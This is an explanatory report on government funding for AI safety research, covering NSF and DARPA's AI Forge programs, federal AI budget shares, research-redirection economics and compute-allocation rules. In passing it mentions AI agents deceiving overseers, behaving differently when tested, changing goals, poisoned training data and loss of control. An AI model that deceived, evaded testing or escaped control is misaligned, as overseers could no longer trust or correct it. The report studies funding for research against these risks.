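ExecutiveGov lists another project on distributional reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest average score. Suppose one route always scores 8, while another scores 10 on 99 trips out of 100 and −100 on the other trip, when the robot hits someone. The riskier route has the higher average:

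0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

Software that learns only average scores would choose the route with the best average, even if that route carried a small chance of disaster. Distributional methods learn the whole range of possible scores, so engineers can tell the software to reject any route with a 1 percent chance of disaster. This works only if the software has learned about the disaster, which is difficult when the disaster is rare.

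The award descriptions state only the projects' aims, and NSF does not appear to have published an evaluation of what the projects achieved, so it is hard to say whether any team produced the end-to-end guarantee NSF asked for or only parts of one.

NSF said the program also covered generative AI, but the projects it publicised leaned towards robots and control systems. The solicitation probably encouraged this, because a collision is much easier to specify than a safe answer from a chatbot. Open Philanthropy may therefore have funded good safety work without doing much about the advanced systems that worried it most.

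### After the second deadline

NSF scheduled only two application deadlines, the last a year before the change of administration, and has since archived the solicitation. Budget cuts in 2025 therefore can't explain why applications closed, but they may help explain why NSF did not start a similar program of its own.

In 2025 NSF announced $100 million for its National AI Research Institutes, which it said would train workers, strengthen American competitiveness and make AI serve the public. By July 2026 lawmakers were asking about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was not aware of the details but thought NSF should be "more deliberative" about what it funds. Kratsios also expected total federal spending on science to fall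 in 2027.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic partner in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, granted $160 million to Resolution, eight times the program's entire planned budget.

### How AI Forge got its agenda

The White House chose AI Forge's three themes, interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a program on them with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at NIST.

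In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to turn the themes into research problems. It brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 challenges, five for each theme, which DARPA published on June 1 in *AI Forge* (2026). DARPA's account of the workshop doesn't mention university researchers, although only they can lead the projects. In DARPA's chip program of the 1970s, by contrast, much of the agenda came from the researchers it funded.

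DARPA uses "interpretability" broadly, to include both explanations for users and research on what happens inside a model. It wants methods that let people predict failures and trace their causes. Suppose an AI agent that manages supplies for a base orders far too much fuel on its 200th step because it saved a wrong number on its 12th. Investigators could rerun the task with that number corrected and see whether the order changes. This wouldn't require access to the model's internal activity, but it could take many reruns to find the step that mattered. DARPA also wants software to produce explanations automatically, but warns that these may be "fluent but unfaithful", a problem its Explainable AI teams had already faced.

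Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly while someone attacks it. Research on it continues the work of GARD and TrojAI, with more emphasis on AI agents and on attackers who use AI. In one challenge, researchers would assume that nobody can check all the data used to train a large model, and would instead try to limit how much any small part of the data can change the model's behaviour, so that a few poisoned files do little harm even if no one finds them.

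The control theme covers ways to keep AI systems doing what people intend and to correct them when they don't. DARPA includes failures in which the training objective doesn't capture what people wanted, so part of what it calls control is alignment research.

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, has published a second version with nine challenges and a fourth theme.

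| Theme | Challenges in June 2026 | Challenges in the revised list | What the revised list covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 | Predicting failures and establishing their causes |
| Control | 5 | 3 | Keeping human authority over AI agents as goals and capabilities change |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 | Resisting attackers who adapt, and recovering from an attack |
| Assurance | None | 2 | Checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, and keeping evidence about a system up to date |

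Frequent revision could help AI Forge avoid starting late, as DARPA's earlier assurance programs did. The new list, for instance, gives more prominence to AI systems that do research on their own. But frequent changes also make planning harder for universities, since a doctoral thesis takes several years and DARPA could drop its subject by the spring.

### A forum with no announced projects yet

Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the forum through which universities compete for money. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. A university with many relevant groups must therefore choose among them before DARPA sees any of their ideas.

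DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request for information, suggested $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards a year. The forum capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million. Teams request computing and credits for companies' models separately, so they could receive resources beyond the cap. They are expected to release their results under open-source licences.

Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead projects. Other foreign researchers working in the United States may join with government approval. By comparison, Britain's Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries.

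DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but neither DARPA nor Riverside Research appears to have announced an award by early December 2026. The forum's public page listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

### Safety for the sake of national security

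One of DARPA's two main reasons for the program is that military AI may have to make life-or-death decisions faster than people can supervise them, while companies neglect the resulting problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Matthew Marge, the program's manager, put the point about companies more strongly in a talk that August: "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*).

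DARPA's reason is convincing for some of the challenges. Few commercial customers need an AI system to keep working while a hostile state attacks it on a battlefield. It is less convincing for interpretability, because companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire already pay for much of that research. Public money can still let outsiders check the companies' methods, but that is not the reason DARPA gives.

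The other reason is that DARPA expects the research to help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. It also wants American AI to be as secure and reliable as it is capable. Reliability and human understanding are therefore partly means to wider use. A good test should be able to show that a system isn't ready, but an agency that measures success by adoption may not welcome that result.

There is a good case for seeking funding on national security grounds. The current administration has moved away from the language of AI safety. NIST (2025) described the plan to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which would serve as the industry's main contact in government. The center has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a mandate to evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical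 weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. A proposal to protect military systems therefore has more obvious backers than one to study misaligned AI.

AI Forge has 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and IARPA. If one sponsor loses interest, others could still support the work, and any of them might use the results. But the funding is not secure yet. DARPA programs are temporary, and the history of the Orange Book shows that agencies can ask for safer technology without buying it.

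The framing also helps universities get access to advanced models. Companies sit on the program's scientific advisory board and are supposed to provide computing and model credits, which could let a small university group run experiments it could not afford by itself. DARPA offers the companies more credibility with national security customers and a chance to influence how the government verifies AI.

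Access may be more limited for interpretability, though. In the first round, teams use cloud services instead of running the companies' models on their own machines. Credits for a closed model usually let teams see its answers but not its internal activity. Unless companies make special arrangements, some teams will have to study models with public weights and hope that the results also apply to the most advanced models.

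Critics of the framing could point to DARPA's challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. DARPA writes that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", then asks researchers to make it secure against attack. It had therefore decided that the benefits justify the risks before the research began. NSF had also been interested in systems that keep adapting, but it expected rigorous evidence from anyone claiming that such a system was safe. The revised list no longer has a separate challenge on continual learning, so the example matters less for future projects, but it shows how a military need can limit the questions researchers ask.

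Another limitation is that DARPA mostly judges behaviour by what the operator intends. An AI system that an officer used to monitor peaceful protesters would meet all three of the program's original aims if it followed instructions, explained its choices and resisted hackers. Research on misuse by authorised users, on chatbots that encourage delusions, or on AI that helps a few people gain too much power fits poorly into this agenda. So does research on whether the military should use AI for a particular job.

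The framing allows more technical work than its language suggests. DARPA asks for tests that look for deception and changing goals, and recognises that an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. These are central problems in alignment, and a method that solves them for a military planner would probably also help with a civilian assistant. The framing is a reasonable way to fund shared technical tools, but other funders will have to cover questions about who controls AI and when not to use it.

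### The Genesis Mission

Seven weeks after DARPA launched AI Forge, federal agencies pledged more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up science with AI. The White House had announced it in November 2025 without a defined budget. Its aims are progress in energy, discovery science and national security, according to Jennifer Irving's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding to 5 UT* (2026). Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and pay for research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities.

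*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research in biggest federal science* (Stan, 2026) reports that the federal AI research mission led by the Energy Department selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The department had announced $293 million for these grants, just over $1 million per project, so most of the $5 billion is for other things.

The White House did not name AI safety as one of the purposes, and it announced no separate budget for safety. Individual projects may still include some checks on their AI systems. University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team will speed up* (2026) describes an autonomous AI platform that combines electron microscopy with computer models to find stronger, more heat-resistant materials. Researchers can make a promising material and heat it until it fails, which is a good check on the platform's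 prediction. This test doesn't show whether the AI would refuse to design something dangerous, or what it would do if it could order supplies and run experiments without supervision.

AI Forge's revised challenges include verifying scientific results that experts can't easily judge and controlling AI systems that do research. The government is already paying to build autonomous scientific systems through the Genesis Mission, but AI Forge, through which it plans to study how to check and control them, has announced no projects. The Genesis Mission could pay for some of that work directly, for instance by requiring teams that build autonomous laboratories to test them for unsafe behaviour. Setting aside 1 percent of the $5 billion would provide $50 million, two and a half times what NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

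## What share of public AI research money went to safety

Government programs for AI safety and assurance are small compared with total government spending on AI research. Budgets rarely show what share these programs receive, because agencies classify spending by department, technology and stage of development. A grant for a more reliable drone may appear under aircraft, autonomy or AI, and its description may not mention reliability. Researchers have therefore searched budget documents and solicitations for signs of safety work.

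### Searching the Pentagon's budget for "trust"

One of the fullest attempts is *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. It is based on a search of the documents that DARPA and the armed services sent to Congress to justify their 2020 research budgets. It covers basic, applied and advanced research but not the later development of weapons, which costs far more.

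The documents list funding at three levels. A program element, such as DARPA's "Defense Research Sciences", contains projects, and most projects contain smaller items that the researchers called components. The researchers counted 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components, and searched every description for keywords. They classified an item as autonomy research if its description included words such as "unmanned", "robot" and "swarm", and as AI research if it included phrases such as "machine learning" and "neural network". They found 789 autonomy components and 287 AI components, with 198 in both groups.

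Even the total for AI depended on how the researchers counted it. The AI components alone came to about $5.9 billion for 2018 to 2020. The maximum estimate was about $11.6 billion, but it included the full cost of every program element or project that matched an AI keyword, and so a lot of unrelated work. The Air Force's "University Research Initiatives", for example, matched because its description lists AI among its topics, alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks, but none of its six components contained an AI keyword. The smaller figure is probably too low, because some projects don't report costs by component.

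Only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (2.3 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (3.8 percent) mentioned "trust". The researchers cared about this word because the military wants people and machines to work in teams, and soldiers may trust a machine too little or too much. After Patriot missiles hit friendly forces in 2003, investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

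These percentages could be far too low as estimates of safety's share. DARPA's Assured Autonomy and GARD programs count as safety work under almost any definition, but a manager could describe either one accurately without using the word "trust". The percentages could also be too high, because the word appears in descriptions of capability work. One DARPA project in the same documents aims to make machines "trusted partners to human operators", partly by getting them to understand speech and answer questions. That project also funded Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI, so only part of it should count as safety work. In addition, a word count gives a $1 million component the same weight as a $100 million one.

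Konaev and colleagues did not count safety and security work, because military writers use "robust", "resilient", "security" and "safety" so often that a search for these words would return many irrelevant programs. They read the program descriptions instead, and judged that most of the hundreds of autonomy and AI programs did not mention features such as reliability, interpretability or assurance. Experts they consulted, including some at the Pentagon, largely agreed.

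This is good evidence that the military rarely made safety a stated goal of its AI research, but weaker evidence about what the researchers did, because a short budget description leaves out most of a project. The list of exceptions was also generous. Along with GARD, it included DARPA's Learning with Less Labels, a program to train models with fewer labelled examples, which makes them cheaper to build but not obviously safer.

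### Flaws as a reason for more funding

Solicitations reveal more than budget lines because they usually explain what is wrong with current technology. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website and kept 7,187 documents that the Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search the text, group programs that recurred each year and sort passages into 40 topics. Then they chose some documents to read closely.

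They call one recurring argument "one small problem". A solicitation praises a method, notes a limitation and asks for research to overcome it, often so that the method will work in military conditions. For example, a 2021 solicitation noted the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at games such as chess and Go, but said it was unclear whether it would work on practical problems.

Some of the admitted flaws are safety problems. In solicitations from 2017 and 2018, the military criticised deep learning's "crippling fragility", and in several it told applicants not to use the method. In a 2021 solicitation, it predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but also noted that deep learning offers few guarantees about behaviour. By then, the military had begun to treat this flaw as a research topic instead of a reason to choose another method.

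Research on making AI systems harder to fool can count as either safety or capability work. A target-recognition system that is harder to fool may be less likely to mistake a school bus for a tank, but it also makes the weapon that uses it more effective.

Funders outside the military also make the "one small problem" argument. A medical charity that funds a promising drug, for example, has to explain what the drug can't do yet. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that agencies are careless about flaws. The change in attitude to deep learning suggests carelessness more strongly, because the solicitations cited little evidence that the method had become dependable.

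Widder and colleagues also argue that agencies and researchers set the agenda together, which they call "mutual enlistment". New techniques tended to appear in solicitations shortly after they became popular at universities. In 2013 a social science program changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. Agencies, in turn, told applicants that their work should relate to national security, even in solicitations for "basic research". If this account is right, the small amount of safety work in defence budgets partly reflects what academics were offering.

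The study describes its readings as indicative and did not try to measure how often each theme occurred, so it can't show how common any of them was. It is also openly critical of military funding, and a more sympathetic reader might have picked different examples from the same 7,187 documents. Solicitations show what an agency wanted, which may differ from what it eventually paid for.

### The federal AI research budget

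The White House publishes an official count of federal funding for AI research in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The count includes programs mainly about AI and the AI-related parts of other computing research. The total is about $4.2 billion for 2025 and $2.8 billion in the budget request for 2026.

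| Agency | 2025 estimate ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| NSF | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Department of Energy | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| Defence, except DARPA | 530.6 | 394.3 |
| DARPA | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| NIST | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| Others | 480.6 | 336.8 |
| Total | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The 2026 column overstates the cuts because Congress gave all five agencies covered by the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. For 2027, the administration proposed $1.2 billion for AI across the Department of Energy (GovExec, 2026), although part of that will support supercomputers.

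Other counts of the same spending don't match the official one. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* reports that the Army alone requested $486 million for basic AI research and development, more than the official count for all of defence outside DARPA.

The supplement gives no amount for safety. One of its six focus areas for AI is "security and resilience", which includes research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems controllable. But that area also covers defence against AI-driven cyberattacks and has no budget of its own.

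The document's description of AI research never uses the word "safety", but its description of robotics research uses it repeatedly, often about keeping robots from injuring people nearby. A keyword search for "safety" would therefore find standards for robots and miss interpretability. The current administration has also moved away from the language of AI safety, so a count over several years could show a decline even if researchers were doing the same work.

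### Research money that buys drones

The Pentagon's requests for autonomy are much larger than the official AI research budget. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon formally unveils $961.6 billion budget for 2026, with reconciliation help* (2025). The request included $9.4 billion for drone aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater vehicles, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software and other supporting technology. A keyword search described in Sherman's *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (2025) found the money in hundreds of budget lines, including some in procurement documents.

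The Pentagon requested even more for 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", including $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. By comparison, MeriTalk puts the Pentagon's entire 2027 request for science and technology at $25.7 billion.

The Pentagon requested the drone money as research and development, but most of it is not for research in the usual sense. "You can buy items with research and development," a general told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). About $16.9 billion would buy unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites against drones, and $13.5 billion would pay for logistics. Only $4.5 billion is for the software that lets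 autonomous systems work together. That amount includes testing, so it could pay for some assurance work, but the overview doesn't give a figure for it.

The Pentagon is unlikely to get all of this money. It requested nearly all the drone funding through a one-time spending bill, and *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who oversee the defence budget doubted such a bill would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's $350 billion in one-time requests into the regular budget, but that money has to cover missile defence and other priorities as well as drones.

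### A share under two definitions

The official figures allow a rough calculation of safety's share of federal AI research in 2026:

share = safety spending / all AI research spending

A narrow definition might include only CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI models. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give its budget as $11.0 million, before a proposed increase to $28.0 million in 2027. The share is then

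11.0 / 2,822.8 = 0.4%

A broad definition might include all of NIST's AI research, since the agency specialises in measurement and testing, and the AI-related part of federal research on cybersecurity and privacy, which is $65.6 million. This gives

(54.1 + 65.6) / 2,822.8 = 4.2%

The share under the broad definition is about eleven times the share under the narrow one, and both definitions have faults. The narrow definition leaves out safety research funded by NSF and DARPA, and it includes CAISI even though part of CAISI's job is to promote the adoption of American AI. The broad definition also leaves out DARPA and most of NSF's AI research, but it includes projects that use AI to protect ordinary computer networks. Adding all of DARPA's AI research would raise the share to 12.8 percent, but much of that research is capability work.

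The share depends even more on the choice of total. CAISI's proposed $28.0 million for 2027 is 0.03 percent of the Pentagon's $102.5 billion request. That comparison counts drones and data centres as AI research, so it is a poor guide to what researchers work on.

The estimate for NSF alone is a little firmer. NSF planned to put about $15 million of its own money into Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its main AI safety program, over two rounds of applications, or roughly $7.5 million a year. That is about 0.9 percent of the $825 million it spent on AI research in 2024. NSF also funds relevant work through its ordinary grants, which would raise the share by an unknown amount.

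A reasonable guess is that safety received a few percent of American public funding for AI research, civilian and defence combined. This fits with what Konaev and colleagues found, that most defence programs did not mention safety, but the published budgets can't rule out a share two or three times as high.

### Other countries and published papers

Comparing countries is harder because each government categorizes its spending differently. Britain's October 2026 package had no separate amount for alignment research. In the European Union, the AI Act will require companies to test some high-risk systems themselves, so part of the spending on assurance will appear in company accounts instead of research budgets. For China, Konaev and colleagues cite earlier Georgetown research suggesting that public AI spending goes mainly to applied research and experimental development. That spending could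 include a lot of product testing, but probably less of the basic research that alignment needs.

Counting papers avoids some of these problems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the same Georgetown center, estimated that about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. This is close to the guess for American spending, but paper counts don't show how much money was spent, since a theorist can write a paper with a laptop while an experiment on a large model may need millions of dollars' worth of computing.

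Acknowledgements in papers are also an unreliable guide to who pays for safety research. University researchers usually thank the agencies that gave them grants, but company researchers are paid a salary and often have no grant to mention. Counting acknowledgements would therefore exaggerate the government's share.

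## Whether public money can redirect research toward alignment

A government could spend more on AI safety research, which may get only a few percent of public AI research money. The effect would depend partly on whether researchers who now study other subjects would switch. Economists have studied related questions outside AI. One study measured how readily medical scientists change subject, and another tested whether the US Air Force gets more from companies by naming the technology it wants or by letting them propose one.

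### The price of a change of subject

In most competitions run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, scientists propose their own topics. In others, NIH sets money aside for a topic and issues a solicitation. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these targeted solicitations to estimate what it costs to change a scientist's direction. Software scored how closely each solicitation matched a scientist's earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money available and the expected number of rivals.

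The data covered about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a solicitation, of which 5.5 in every 10,000 led to an application. In one estimate, a solicitation one standard deviation closer to a scientist's familiar work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1 percent of matches had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

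Myers concluded that moving a scientist one standard deviation away from past work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. That money buys only a small change in research. In an example from Myers, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species, and a project one standard deviation further away would test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in that species.

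An applicant's expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so an agency can raise expected funding without making grants larger. With a one-in-ten chance of winning $400,000, expected funding is $40,000. Funding four applicants in ten raises that to $160,000, but it also quadruples the agency's total spending.

Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursued them. But the change of direction may not last. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), which summarizes the earlier version of Myers's paper, reports that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended.

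### Open calls and narrow ones

The Air Force study compares two competitions for small companies that ran side by side from 2018. In the conventional one, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In the open one, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many won. Companies just above and just below the cut-off are probably very similar, so later differences between them are good evidence of the award's effect. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before.

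| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect relative to the sample average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence contract outside the small-business program | +11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 percentage points | 178% |
| At least one patent | +8.9 percentage points | 79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 percentage points | 194% |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though they paid about $150,000, three times as much as open awards. But they made companies more likely to win further small-business awards. Policymakers dislike this because some companies live on such awards without selling the military anything it uses.

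The open competition attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the conventional program, and conventional awards did increase patenting when their topics were less specific.

### Medicine, defence start-ups and AI

Changing subject should require less spending on equipment in AI than in medicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while many AI researchers can start on a new problem with the same software and a computing account. But Myers's estimate also reflects expertise and personal preference, which are just as hard to replace in AI. A complexity theorist who takes up alignment has much more to learn than a researcher who moves from fooling image classifiers to the closely related problem of attacks on chatbots.

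AI researchers also have better alternatives to government funding than biomedical scientists do. NIH dominates academic medicine in America, so a scientist who ignores its priorities gives up a lot. An AI researcher who dislikes a government's topic can join a company for a much higher salary. Redirecting established AI researchers could therefore cost more than Myers's figure, despite the cheaper equipment. Britain's Alignment Project had plenty of applicants, but nobody knows how many would have worked on something similar anyway.

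NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted solicitations to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Scientists had probably found those areas less attractive to begin with. The same was true of alignment for many years, which makes the NIH data more relevant to it.

The Air Force result is harder to apply to alignment. Howell and colleagues think open calls worked partly because companies could adapt products they were already developing for private customers and might win a large military contract. Some alignment work, such as building tools for monitoring AI agents, also has customers, but a proof about when a model could deceive its overseers has no obvious buyer. The study also measured contracts, investment and patents, all of which a company could gain with a product that made AI systems more dangerous.

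An alignment funder is also unlikely to invite proposals without restricting their subject. It can specify the problem and leave the method open, as the Alignment Project did, but neither study tested this approach. The finding about less specific Air Force topics is the nearest evidence in favour of it.

### A mission program for alignment

Supporters of a dedicated program argue that some safety problems are too large for scattered grants and too unprofitable for companies. A program manager could keep several teams working on one such problem for years and stop lines of work that fail.

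A survey of what modest sums could achieve partly supports this view. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas within their expertise from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each area they rated from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and for tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress). An area's "promise" score is the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

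| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
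| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Nine people rated the oversight of agents, so that score is somewhat more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area and had reason to think their own subject deserved money, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

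Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, which a funder could support with ordinary grants. Respondents rated another eight areas as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. Some were security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights from theft and securing the supply chain for hardware and software. The others aimed to understand models more deeply, including how to extract the knowledge a model contains. O'Brien and colleagues think these eight areas probably need larger, multi-year programs.

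A sceptic could reply that a mission program needs a goal precise enough to manage, and alignment doesn't have one. If the manager picks a poor measure, dozens of teams will spend years improving their scores on it. The conventional Air Force awards show that narrow requests can produce repeat winners and little else. Myers's results also suggest that many outsiders would move into alignment only for a lot of money.

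This objection is much weaker for security engineering. A program manager can hire attackers to try to steal a model's weights, much as DARPA tested its secure helicopter. For research on what a model has learned, nobody can yet specify a comparable test, so a manager would do better to fund several competing approaches and expect to revise the program's goals.

### Safety as a condition of capability funding

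Others argue that a separate safety program lets everyone else ignore safety, so agencies should require assurance work in every program that makes AI more capable. An agency spending $10 million on warehouse robots, for example, could reserve $1 million of it for a second team that tries to make them fail near people. That team would study the actual robots while their designers could still change them, so assurance work wouldn't have to catch up with capability, as it did in TrojAI and Assured Autonomy.

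Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a much larger commitment in *Science* in 2024, calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that companies were racing to make AI more capable while safety research lagged behind, and that the problems were too serious to leave until later. A third of the US government's request for civilian and defence AI research in 2026 would be about $940 million.

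A fixed share is easy to announce and to compare between funders, but it depends on what counts as safety. Under the two definitions discussed earlier, the American share of the same budget was either 0.4 or 4.2 percent. An agency ordered to reach a third could move much of the way to that target by relabelling its work on reliable drones, much as some program managers relabelled their projects after the Mansfield Amendment.

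Supporters can answer that a condition on each program is harder to evade than a required share of the whole budget. The agency could name the tests in the solicitation, pay a separate team to run them and withhold the next phase of funding until it has the results. That would be expensive for a small theoretical project, where there may be nothing to test, so the requirement would have to vary with how close the work is to a usable system.

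The proposal has a larger gap, because companies train the most capable models with their own money. An agency's grant conditions don't bind a company that takes no grants. Bengio and colleagues included companies in the proposal for this reason, but a public funder can only ask them to comply. To require compliance, a government would have to pass a law or offer a contract that the company wants.

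### Computing power, model access and rules

Some people therefore conclude that grants are the wrong tool. An agency can pay a university group's salaries, but the group still can't train a leading model, and a company may not let it examine the internals of one. They think governments should provide what academics can't buy or regulate what companies do with their own resources. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to leading models, citing the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that gives researchers computing power.

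Voluntary promises by companies are a poor substitute for rules. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligent AI. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for that work.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what a regulator might require instead. In the main case, a company starts with 50 percent of its computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of losing control of AI during that time, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

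Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later moment. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, since a company also learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Suppose the regulator is willing to let customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months. That allows it to cut their share of computing from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise the safety share to 14.8 percent. The speed of learning rises to

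½ + ½ × √(14.8 / 5) = 1.36

so safety knowledge grows 36 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. The regulator can do better at the same cost by acting early. If 25.8 percent goes to safety until AI has covered the first 30 percent of the way, and 5 percent after that, the probability falls to 52 percent. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less because the early models are less useful to them.

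The regulator could also take the computing from capability research. This slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research now uses. In the main case, if customers could use all of that computing, taking computing from customers now costs less than taking it from research. Taking it from research costs less if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's computing. According to figures that Gan takes from Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and the company's own use, so the share for research could still be below 64 percent.

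The probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a finer version of the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent. More importantly, Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is much less productive than that, moving computing to it will achieve much less.

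The best argument for keeping grants is that extra computing is worth more to researchers who have good ideas for using it, and a government can't create those ideas by ordering a company to reserve chips. Computing also doesn't pay for doctoral students, and some of the theory behind debate or verification needs very little of it. The regulator in Gan's model can see exactly how the company uses its computing. In practice, cloud providers can distinguish training models from running them for customers, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. A regulator would need experts from outside the company to judge that, and public grants are one of the main ways to train them.

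Grants and rules serve different purposes. Researchers need computing power and model access most for experiments on the largest models, where a small grant achieves little. But a rule that sets a minimum share for safety would be easy to game until people agree on which work counts as safety.

### Safety research that advances capabilities

The last position is that more safety research might not help. Some of it makes AI more capable, and some safety measures improve anyway as models become more capable. In either case, public funding may achieve little.

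Training from human feedback is the classic example of the first problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. The method later helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. It made them better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, but also far more useful, which helped start a commercial race.

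Richard Ren and colleagues studied the second problem in 2024. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability tests into one general score per model, then checked how closely each safety test tracked it. Many tracked it closely. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models identically. The researchers called presenting gains in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing".

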